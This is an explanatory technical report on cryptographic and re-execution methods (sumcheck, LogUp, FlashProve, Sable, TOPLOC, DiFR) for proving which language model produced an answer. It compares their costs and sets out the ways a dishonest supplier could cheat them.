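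The vector test still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, and B contains the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about one number from A and one from B.

The proof relies on extending each matrix beyond its rows and columns. For a matrix with two rows, let s = 0 stand for the first row and s = 1 for the second. The formula (1 − s) × first row + s × second row gives the correct row for both values, and it can also be evaluated at any other s. A second variable, t, does the same for columns.

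Suppose the verifier picks s = 2 and t = 3. (Real challenges are enormous random numbers.) The rows of C combine to −(19, 22) + 2 × (43, 50) = (67, 78), and the columns then combine to −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100. The rows of A combine to (5, 6) and the columns of B to (8, 10). If C = AB, these have to satisfy

$$5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100,$$

which they do. To avoid computing this sum, the verifier asks the prover for a polynomial g(k) whose values at k = 0 and k = 1 are the two terms:

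$$g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k^2.$$

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. It now only has to check one value from the extended A, which should be 5 + 4 = 9, and one from the extended B, which should be 8 + 8 = 16. Their product is 144, which equals g(4).

If the supplier changes the last entry of C to 51, the 100 becomes 106, so the prover must send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, so the false one almost certainly disagrees with the true one at the verifier's random k. The prover must then also lie about a value from A or B, which later steps of the proof will expose.

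This example needs one round because the sum has two terms. With more terms, the prover and verifier number them in binary and use one round per digit, so each round halves the number of terms left. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that Solberg tested, works with rows of 5,120 numbers. A sum of that length is padded with zeros to 8,192 terms, so it needs 13 rounds, and the prover sends at most three numbers in each.

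### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Field arithmetic has no natural equivalent of an exponential, a square root or a rounded division. Dividing 1 by 2 in the field gives (p + 1)/2, which is no use in a language model. For square roots and division, Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the result, and the proof only has to confirm it. For example, to prove that the square root of 150, rounded down, is 12, the prover only has to show that 144 ≤ 150 < 169, which is much easier than proving every step of a square-root algorithm.

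The prover uses a public table for exponentials. The main example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 4, 3 and 1. The model subtracts each from the highest score, giving 0, 1 and 3. It looks these up in a table of $1024 \times e^{-x}$, rounded to whole numbers, and gets 1024, 377 and 51. Dividing each by their sum, 1,452, gives shares of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, each within 0.001 of the exact softmax.

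The prover then has to show that every value it used really comes from the table. A common method, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. If the prover used the values $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ and claims to have used table entry v a total of m(v) times, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}.$$

Suppose the table contains 7, 8 and 9, and the prover looked up 7 twice and 9 once. Both sides equal 2/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 9). If the prover had used 10, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 10), and no term on the right side could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z, where a false equation almost always fails. A table of exponentials contains pairs of inputs and outputs, so the prover first combines each pair into one number using another random multiplier.

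In a small field, a supplier can cheat LogUp by repeating a false value. If the supplier uses the false value 10 exactly p times, the fractions add up to p/(Z − 10), which is zero in the field, so the false lookups don't affect the equation. That would take two billion false lookups, but a large proof can contain that many. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than p and checks each group separately.

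The tables also need a public commitment, because a supplier that could alter the exponential table later could change the model without changing its weights.

### Linking the layers and opening the weights

In the sumcheck example, the verifier still had to confirm that the value from A was 9 and the value from B was 16. In a language model, A typically holds numbers from the previous step, so the claim about A becomes the starting point for checking that step. The proof works backwards from the output through every layer to the input tokens, so a supplier cannot prove one layer correctly and then feed different numbers into the next.

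In Wang's method, the prover divides the computation into small pieces and proves each one separately. To link the layers, it condenses each layer's output into a single number using powers of a random value, and shows that the next layer's input gives the same number. It then merges the proofs in pairs until only one remains.

The claim about B concerns the weights, so it must be checked against the commitment. The supplier uses a polynomial commitment, which allows it to prove one value of the extended matrix without sending the matrix. With an ordinary hash of the weights file, the verifier would need the whole file to recompute the hash.

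Sable builds its commitment from an error-correcting code. It treats a list of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as there are weights. For example, the weights (3, 5) give 3 + 5X, whose values at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 13, 18 and 23. The weights (2, 6) give 8, 14, 20 and 26, which match at only one of the four points. Any two different lists give different values at more than half the points, so a few random checks can tell them apart. The supplier publishes a commitment to a Merkle tree of these values. For each proof, the supplier repeatedly combines the values in pairs until only the claimed number is left, and the verifier checks this process at random positions.

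These random checks reveal some of the encoded weights. Sable does not hide these values, so its proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight, and recommends Sable only for open models. A zero-knowledge version must add random values to the commitment and to the prover's messages so that what the verifier sees is independent of the weights.

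### Removing the conversation

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends a new random number after each of the prover's messages. This would be impractical for a busy service, and the result would convince only the verifier, because an outsider could not tell whether the supplier and the customer had agreed on the random numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. The prover hashes the public claim and every message so far, and uses the result as the next random number. If the prover changes an earlier message, every later random number changes. Anyone who receives the finished proof can recompute the hashes and check the proof without contacting the supplier. Qu and colleagues point out that some earlier designs cannot be converted, so only the verifier that took part in the exchange can check their proofs.

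A cheating supplier can now make many attempts in private, varying its messages until the hashes let a false proof pass. If each attempt had a one in two billion chance of success, an ordinary computer could soon find such a proof. Sable therefore draws its random numbers from larger fields, the smallest with about $2^{124}$ elements. Solberg calculates an overall error of $2^{-103}$, taking into account the extra computing work that the protocol requires for each attempt. A supplier that computed $2^{60}$ hashes would succeed with a probability of at most about $2^{-43}$, or one in nine trillion.

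When the finished proof is also short and quick to check, cryptographers call it a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

### Why proving is expensive and checking is cheap

Most of the computation in running a model is matrix multiplication, which sumcheck can prove with fairly little extra computation. Multiplying a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix takes about 107 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck prover's work is roughly proportional to the number of entries in the two matrices, about 47 million.

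Most of the prover's work is outside the multiplications. A GPU running the model discards each intermediate value after using it. The prover has to commit to many of these values, which means encoding and hashing them, and then prove that each rounding step and table lookup was correct. Solberg's example with 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion committed values.

Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, is especially costly for long texts. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each with 40 attention heads that compare every token with itself and all earlier tokens. For 16,384 tokens, this gives

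$$\frac{16{,}384^2}{2} \times 40 \times 64 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{11}$$

comparisons. Each requires a committed value and a table lookup, so attention accounts for about half of all the lookups. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this part of the work. Overall, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

The verifier does none of this work. For the matrix product above, it receives 13 short polynomials, evaluates each at a few points and checks one value from each matrix. It must repeat this for every layer and also check the lookups and hashes, so a complete check may still take several seconds.

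### The proof covers an integer model

A proof for the integer model does not automatically apply to the floating-point model that most suppliers run. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. A single different token changes the input for every token after it. If the same rate applied independently to each token, the two versions would produce the same ten-token answer about 23% of the time. Models often assign a higher probability to their top token when continuing their own text, so agreement may be more common than this, but long answers will still often differ.

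Much of this may not affect quality. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of maths problems. But the proof requires exact agreement, so an equally good answer with different wording cannot pass.

The original is also hard to define precisely, because floating-point results depend on the order of the calculations. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order depending on its software and on how many requests it handles at once, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers.

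Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself. The customer receives exactly what the proof covers, including any loss of quality. The contract should name this integer version. In Sable's serving software, it generated text 30% faster than the 16-bit version with one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format.

Song objects that this forces suppliers to change how they run their models. An honest supplier that keeps serving the floating-point version will sometimes be unable to prove its answer. These failures also reveal information, because whether the two versions diverge depends on hidden values inside the model. Song instead proposes proving that each operation stayed within the rounding error expected for the actual hardware. This prevents small errors from accumulating across operations, but the proof supports a weaker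 claim, since a supplier can deviate within the tolerance.

### Whole answers, random choices and hidden text

A language model writes one token at a time, but each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The prover can therefore run the model once over the finished text and show that every token follows from the ones before it, instead of proving each step separately. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves the finished sequence instead of reproducing the whole generation process.

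If the model picks tokens at random, the claim has to include the source of the randomness. Otherwise the supplier could keep sampling until it got an answer it liked, and prove that one. Sable computes a seed by hashing the customer's nonce with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. The seed determines a number between 0 and 1 for each token the model generates. If "blue" has a probability of 0.8 and "grey" 0.1, a number below 0.8 selects "blue" and one between 0.8 and 0.9 selects "grey". The supplier could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a nonce that produces an answer it likes, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

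The proof must also cover the rule for when an answer ends. Otherwise, the beginning of any valid answer would pass as a complete answer, and a supplier could save money by cutting answers short. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a shortened answer as valid.

Hidden prompts are harder to handle. Sable requires the customer to see the entire input and rejects proofs with hidden text at the start. A zero-knowledge proof can instead make the hidden text part of the witness. If s is the hidden prompt, $C_s$ a public commitment to it, h the hidden reasoning and r the random seed, the supplier proves that it knows W, s and h such that

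$$W \text{ opens } C, \quad s \text{ opens } C_s, \quad M_W(s, x; r) = (h, y).$$

The customer sees only x and y, but the proof covers every hidden token.

The proof needs the commitment to s because, without it, a supplier could secretly instruct the model to repeat a text that someone else had written. The model would probably comply, and the supplier could then prove that the named model had produced the text. This would work for almost any text, though it would cost more than honest service. Song's design includes such a commitment and also prevents the customer's text from turning into the special tokens that separate one part of a conversation from another.

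### What a valid proof does not claim

A valid proof does not show that the answer is true, safe or useful. If the committed model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the supplier can still produce a valid proof for that answer. The proof can show that the model used search results or other outside information, but not that the information was accurate. It also does not show that C is a commitment to the advertised model.

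A proof also doesn't show when or where the computation took place. South and colleagues recommend "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later, perhaps only after a complaint. The supplier may have run the model again to make the proof, on different machines or through a subcontractor. Song points out that rerunning the model saves the supplier no money on that answer, because recomputing everything costs at least as much as honest inference. But a supplier that expects few requests for proof can serve a cheaper model to everyone else, and it will fail to produce a proof only when a customer asks it to prove an answer that the promised model would not have given.

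The proof does not identify the supplier either. With an open model, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can produce a proof for an answer, including the customer, so she still needs a signed receipt to show who sent it. Zero knowledge also doesn't hide her prompt from the supplier, which normally reads it to run the model and can keep a copy.

The mathematical guarantee applies to the protocol as written, but the software may contain mistakes. The FlashProve team proved soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. An error in the program that checks proofs of inference could let a false one pass, so anyone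 who relies on that program should have it reviewed independently.

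## What zero-knowledge systems can prove today and what it costs

By late 2026, a single GPU could prove the output of models with 30 to 400 billion parameters (weights). Proving still takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model, and some proofs cover less of an answer than the published speeds suggest.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

Early systems proved runs of small image-recognition networks. zkLLM, published in 2024, extended the method to large language models. In Solberg's comparison, it took 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 13B over 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment to the weights that took 986 seconds. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. The zkGPT paper does not state how many tokens the proof covered, so its speed per token is unknown.

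The table compares zkLLM with two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable. The last column adjusts for model size and text length.

| System and model | GPU | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per billion parameters per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
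| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Maverick uses about 16 billion of its roughly 401 billion parameters per token, and the last column counts only those 16 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B does badly by this measure partly because the prover must open a commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, including the ones a token doesn't use.

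FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM by the same measure, though newer hardware accounts for some of that. zkLLM is a better baseline for measuring progress than the only earlier proof of Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That proof works out at roughly 3,200 seconds in the last column of the table, about a hundred times slower than zkLLM was in 2024. FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, so comparing it with the earlier Maverick proof gives the much larger speedup also in circulation, more than 5,000 times.

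### DeepProve and NanoZK

Two other 2026 systems are more interesting for their coverage than their speed. DeepProve works on GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. According to Gailly and colleagues, its proofs cover every step from turning tokens into numbers, through every layer, to choosing the most likely next token. If a proof covered only the layers, a supplier could feed them a different question or ignore their result when choosing a token.

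The developers also say that DeepProve's proving time grows more slowly than model size. That may be true over a range of sizes, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the prover has to run the model and larger models take longer to run.

*NanoZK* splits the proof by layer. The supplier runs the model once, records a short value for each boundary between layers, and links these values in a chain of hashes. It can then prove the layers in any order and on any number of machines, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. A 12-layer model needs 14 proofs, because the steps before the first layer and after the last each need their own. Checking all 14 takes about 22 milliseconds in sequence or 2 milliseconds in parallel.

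That is hundreds of times faster than checking a FlashProve proof, but the timing is for circuits (the lists of equations a proof has to satisfy) with only 16,384 rows. A single weight matrix in Qwen2.5-32B can have 26 million entries, so the result is weak evidence of how long it would take to check a proof for a large model. *NanoZK* also includes a procedure for auditors on a limited budget. A customer should ask whether the supplier proved every layer, because one unproved layer can change the answer completely.

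### How FlashProve handles so large a model

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. They released the code on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec gives most of the practical figures.

The supplier first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Each customer downloads this 6.5 MB commitment once. The prover then processes a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second. Each customer receives an 18.78 MB proof, which takes about 17 seconds to check using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. An auditor with many proofs can therefore finish sooner by checking a separate proof on each thread than by using every thread for the same proof.

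Several design choices make this possible:

- The prover does arithmetic only for the experts that each token uses.
- It works with 64-bit numbers, which fit in one machine word. zkLLM's numbers have about 255 bits and need four words each, so multiplying two of them takes many more steps.
- It loads the weights one layer at a time. One GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough, although the computer also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
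- The 24 requests share the work that depends only on the weights.

Solberg's measurements indicate how much sharing helps. Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together took Sable 2.74 times as long as proving one, and only 2.15 times as long on the mixture of experts. The middle layers of a model all run the same operations, so Solberg also recorded the GPU's instructions for one layer and replayed them for the rest. This cut the proving time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds.

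### One token or the whole answer

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) and other news reports give the speed as 110 tokens a second. This is the rate at which the prover processes text, not the rate at which it proves output. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one to which the committed model assigns the highest probability of following the text in the window. At that setting, the prover confirms one output token for every 1,024 tokens it processes, or about one every nine seconds.

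Proving one token takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time, so proving each token of a 300-token answer would take 46 minutes. A supplier could prove only the last token in 9.3 seconds, but the proof would treat the other 299 tokens as part of the input. A cheap model could have written those 299 tokens, and the proof would still be valid if the last token were one that almost any model would have chosen, such as a full stop.

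FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, if the prompt and answer fit in the window. This takes 9.3 seconds for the whole answer, but the test is looser because a token can pass without being the model's first choice.

The test must tolerate some mismatched tokens if the supplier serves an ordinary 16-bit model. On two sets of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's integer version picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, so a strict test would reject most long answers from an honest supplier. But a looser test is also easier for a substitute model to pass. A close relative of the promised model is the hardest to exclude, as it was for the statistical tests.

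The default setting suits some uses well, such as testing a model with a multiple-choice exam. Constantin reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to be able to confirm that the model they test is the one being served. Each exam answer can be a single letter, which is one token, so proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, if each question fits in the window.

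Sable applies an exact test to every token of an answer. Solberg found that including random sampling added 0.08 MiB to the proof and no measurable time, so overhead alone does not explain why FlashProve leaves sampling out.

### What "70 to 95 times" is measured against

Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running Maverick normally, averaged across tests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison uses vLLM, a popular serving program, with the model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. According to Song, the baseline is prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text. A GPU can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time, so the ratio would usually be lower for a service that produces long answers.

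The ratio of proving time to generation time also depends on how busy the server is. Sable's serving program generates 26.6 tokens a second with Qwen3-32B when it handles one request, and 412 a second across a batch of 32. A 512-token answer therefore takes 19 seconds of GPU time in the first case and 1.2 seconds in the second. The prover does the same work in both cases, so the ratio is about 15 times higher on the busy server.

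Sable's overhead on Qwen2.5-32B is 41 to 50 times, which is lower than FlashProve's, but it is measured against Sable's own serving program. Against a faster 8-bit program, the overhead is about 90 times. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the published ratio for 4,096 tokens is only 17, mainly because Sable's program generates text very slowly with that model. Against prefill alone, the ratio is 41.

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and each fills a 1,024-token window. Generating one FlashProve proof per request would keep about 108 H100s busy around the clock. At the 72-fold ratio, processing the same text without proofs would take the equivalent of one or two H100s. The proofs would total nearly 19 terabytes a day, and checking them all would occupy about 240 processor cores. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes checking as taking little computation and proving as taking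 most of it. That is right for one answer, but checking every answer from a large service also takes considerable computing power.

Better engineering can reduce the overhead, though perhaps not by much. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated from the GPU's specifications how long the necessary operations should take. The finished prover took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as the central estimate. If the estimate is right, perfect engineering of the same design would still leave an overhead of at least 15 times. Larger reductions would require a different proof method, specialised chips, or proving only part of the work.

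### Long prompts, large proofs and worn-out commitments

FlashProve and Sable have different limits, and neither covers everything that a commercial service would need:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text in the published tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output tokens proved | One by default, or all with a looser test | All |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
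| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens and 362 MB for 16,384, with Qwen2.5-32B |
| Checking time on one core or thread | 21 s | 19 s and 40 s for the same proofs |
| Use of one commitment | About 16 million requests | No limit for open models |

A window of 1,024 tokens holds roughly 750 English words, which must include the hidden prompt and the conversation so far. Many requests to coding assistants are far longer. FlashProve's speed would also fall on longer texts, because attention would take up a larger share of the computation. Sable took 253 seconds for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for a single sequence of 16,384, although the total number of tokens was the same. When Solberg tried 32,000 tokens, the GPU ran out of memory.

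Another restriction is the version of the model. FlashProve converted a third party's 4-bit release of Maverick to integer arithmetic, so its proofs don't directly show anything about a host that runs the 8-bit version. FlashProve measured how often the integer version picks a different token but did not run any standard exams on it, so the effect on answer quality is unclear. Solberg did run such exams for Sable.

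Secrecy also limits how many requests each FlashProve commitment can cover, because the random values that hide the weights eventually run out. The maximum is 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or the 16 million requests in the table. One H100 would take nearly five years to reach that limit, while 1,000 would take less than two days. The supplier would then have to take another 39 minutes to make a new commitment and publish it.

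Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs with recursion. A second, much shorter proof would show that the first one passes every check, and customers would need only the second. Most of the checking is hashing, so Solberg first reduced the number of hashing steps from 17.8 million to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof. Proving those steps should take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the main proof takes. The rest of the recursive system, including the part that would hide the weights, does not exist yet.

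### Attestable's figures

The start-up Attestable announced a commercial system and $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026. It says that it has made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical and that others considered this impossible. It describes its benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100, and lists a 16,000-token window and integer matrix multiplication as temporary limitations. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews the announcement.

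These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The window, at least, is plausible, since Sable handles about the same length on one GPU and anyone can run its code. A buyer should ask Attestable the same questions as for the other systems: how many output tokens a proof covers, whether the proof checks random sampling, and which serving program was the baseline.

noze sets the announcement beside a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 42 hours. The preprint does not describe its experimental setup, and one core is a poor match for an H100, so the two results do not show how much faster Attestable's system is.

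### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. One is written in C++ for everyday use. The other, written in Lean, is slow but serves as a reference. The team also used Lean to prove its theorems about the protocol.

The theorems cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The team also proved that the Lean program accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program has no such guarantee. It has only been tested, and it gave the same result as the Lean program on every test proof. Those tests could have missed a mistake that affects only unusual proofs, and a cheating supplier would look for such a mistake. In a serious dispute, both sides could run the slower Lean program on the contested proof.

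Formal methods do not cover the prover at all. This is a greater risk for the supplier than for the customer. A faulty prover can't get a false claim past a sound verifier, so at worst the customer doesn't receive a valid proof. But if the prover generated its random numbers badly, for example, its proofs could leak information about the supplier's weights, even though the protocol itself is zero-knowledge.

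Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe Maverick correctly. If the formal description left out a step of the model, every theorem could still be true. So someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code by hand, and the team provides an interactive viewer to help. Anthropic had a particular reason to want machine-checked theorems, because its model Claude helped build the system and Constantin reports that the team considered Claude's choices hard to audit.

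SP1 Hypercube is a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a project with the security company Nethermind to verify in Lean that its core components are correct. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but the system still had a bug. When a proof system is described as "formally verified", it therefore matters which parts the theorems cover and whether those parts include the program about to be run.

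## Checking by re-running the model or sampling the computation

Proving every step of an answer takes dozens of times as much computation as producing it. A trusted party who has the weights can do a much simpler check by running the same model version on the same input and comparing the results. This party can be the customer, a rival host or an expert witness if the model is open, but has to be an auditor whom the supplier trusts with the weights if it is closed. Either way, the checker has to read the customer's prompt.

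The checker should feed the host's own tokens to the model and compare the numbers at each position. If the model wrote a fresh answer instead, one different token would make the two texts diverge. Using the host's tokens is also faster, because the checker can process the finished text in one pass. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of up to 100 times.

### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

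Two honest runs often produce slightly different numbers because the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers affects the total. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced these differences by running unmodified serving software on rented NVIDIA GPUs.

The chip determines part of the order of additions. For 16-bit numbers, the matrix units of NVIDIA's A100 add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group them differently. Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials. Software determines the rest of the order by choosing one of many small programs, called kernels, for each matrix multiplication. The choice depends on the shape of the matrices, and the kernel determines how to split up the sum.

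Batch size matters for the same reason. A host that processes a request together with three others multiplies larger matrices than one that processes it alone. The software may then pick a different kernel, which slightly changes the numbers for all four requests. The contents of the other requests made no difference in any of Cankaya's tests.

Differences between runs are rarely random. When Cankaya fixed the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards from different cloud companies. The exceptions were some models quantized to integers, whose kernel let many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished. One of these models, Qwen 3 8B, became repeatable when Cankaya switched to another kernel.

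A checker can therefore reproduce the numbers exactly if the host records five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights it deployed
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is a single whole number per step. To check which tokens the host picked, the checker also needs the sampling settings and the random seed.

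The checker does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs. In a test on the attention step of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. An exact check also loses much of the speed advantage of processing the whole text at once, because doing so rounds differently from generating the text token by token.

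An exact match is strong evidence, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. It shows that something in the host's record is wrong or missing. The host may have run a cheaper model, or it may have failed to report a software update. In Cankaya's tests, one major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1–5%.

### What reproducibility costs

Some developers have instead rewritten the kernels so that batch size no longer affects the result. Cankaya reports that this cost Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, about 20% of its throughput in 2025. DeepSeek described the overhead as minimal for its V4 models in 2026. Other published figures measure different things:

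| Approach | Reported cost | What the cost pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | About 20% lower throughput | The same result at any batch size |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | "Minimal" overall, negligible when generating tokens | The same result at any batch size |
| Cankaya's record | One extra number per step | Exact re-runs with ordinary kernels |
| Song's stricter number formats | 1.2–2.7% lower throughput on a model with 0.6 billion parameters | Smaller rounding errors, but not identical results |
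| Verde's operations library | 58–98% slower on one GPU with 32-bit numbers | Reproducible results for settling disagreements |

Only the first two rows describe the same property, and the second is a developer's description of its own work. Cankaya's approach does not change the kernels, but it requires the host to keep an accurate record and the checker to recreate the same conditions.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal numbers

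Many hosts will not keep such a record, so other methods accept small differences. The host saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, and the checker re-runs the model and tests whether the result is close enough to the fingerprint.

TOPLOC takes its fingerprint from the last hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to compute the next token's probabilities. Rounding affects small numbers most, because they often result from subtracting two nearly equal values. Ong and colleagues therefore keep only the 128 largest numbers for every 32 tokens.

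They also found a way to avoid storing the positions of these numbers. Suppose the two largest are 5, at position 1, and 9, at position 3. Both points lie on the line 3 + 2X, so the host stores only 3 and 2. The checker runs the model, finds its own largest numbers at positions 1 and 3, and gets 5 and 9 from the formula. If a different model had its largest numbers at positions 2 and 4, the formula would give 7 and 11, which would almost certainly not match. With 128 points, the formula has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, plus a two-byte number used in the encoding:

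$$128 \times 2 + 2 = 258 \text{ bytes}.$$

The fingerprints for a 600-token answer take up about 5 kilobytes. Storing the full hidden states for just 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much as the fingerprint for those 32 tokens.

In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, Ong and colleagues accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from a different model. They also caught three changes to the hidden prompt. Honest answers passed even when the host and the checker used different GPUs. However, the researchers chose their pass thresholds after studying errors in the same kind of experiment, so the perfect score may be somewhat optimistic. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, so the checker may need the same hardware and attention software as the host to detect that change reliably.

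A more serious weakness is that a host can generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the promised model over the finished text in one pass. The fingerprints will be genuine, and the host still saves money because this pass costs much less than generating the text with the promised model. So TOPLOC shows that the promised model processed the answer, but not that it generated it.

SVIP, a method from 2024, also uses the last hidden state but avoids a full re-run. A small extra network turns the hidden state into a label that the customer can also work out from the prompt and a secret. If the labels disagree, the customer suspects a substitution. Song reports a false negative rate under 5% and a false positive rate under 3%. Each model needs its own trained extra network, and a trusted intermediary has to hand out the secrets and keep replacing them, since a host could obtain one by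 posing as a customer.

### Comparing tokens drawn with the same seed

DiFR, published in 2025, checks how tokens are chosen, which TOPLOC does not. The host and the checker agree on the random seed in advance, so the seed and the promised model's probabilities determine every token, as in Sable. Rounding matters only when the random number for a token falls very close to the boundary between two choices, so an honest host's tokens will occasionally differ from the checker's. A cheaper model has different boundaries throughout, so its tokens will differ more often.

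The host doesn't need to send extra data, because the tokens are the evidence. The checker runs the model once over the full text, using the weights, the sampling settings and the seed. A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations instead of tokens, much as TOPLOC does.

According to Song, DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so this is close to perfect separation. An auditor can't predict the false alarm rate from AUC alone, because that rate depends on the threshold the auditor sets.

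| Method | What the supplier sends | What the checker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Weights and full text | One pass over the text |
| SVIP | Data from the last hidden state | The extra network and a secret | Training for each model and regular new secrets |
| DiFR | Nothing beyond the tokens, or compressed internal numbers | Weights, full text, settings and seed | One pass over the text |

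### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

If a host and a checker get different results and neither trusts the other, a third party can settle the dispute through refereed delegation, a method that predates large language models. The two sides search for the first step at which their computations differ, and the third party recomputes only that step instead of re-running the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for neural networks.

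Suppose an answer took 1,000,000 steps. Each side first commits to a list with one entry per step, containing the result of that step and a hash of all earlier results. If two entries match, everything before them matches too. The sides agree on the input (step 0) and disagree on the final output. Suppose their first difference is at step 700,001:

| Round | Step compared | Do the entries match? | Where the first difference must be |
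|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,501 to 750,000 |

Each round halves the range, so the number of rounds is

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20.$$

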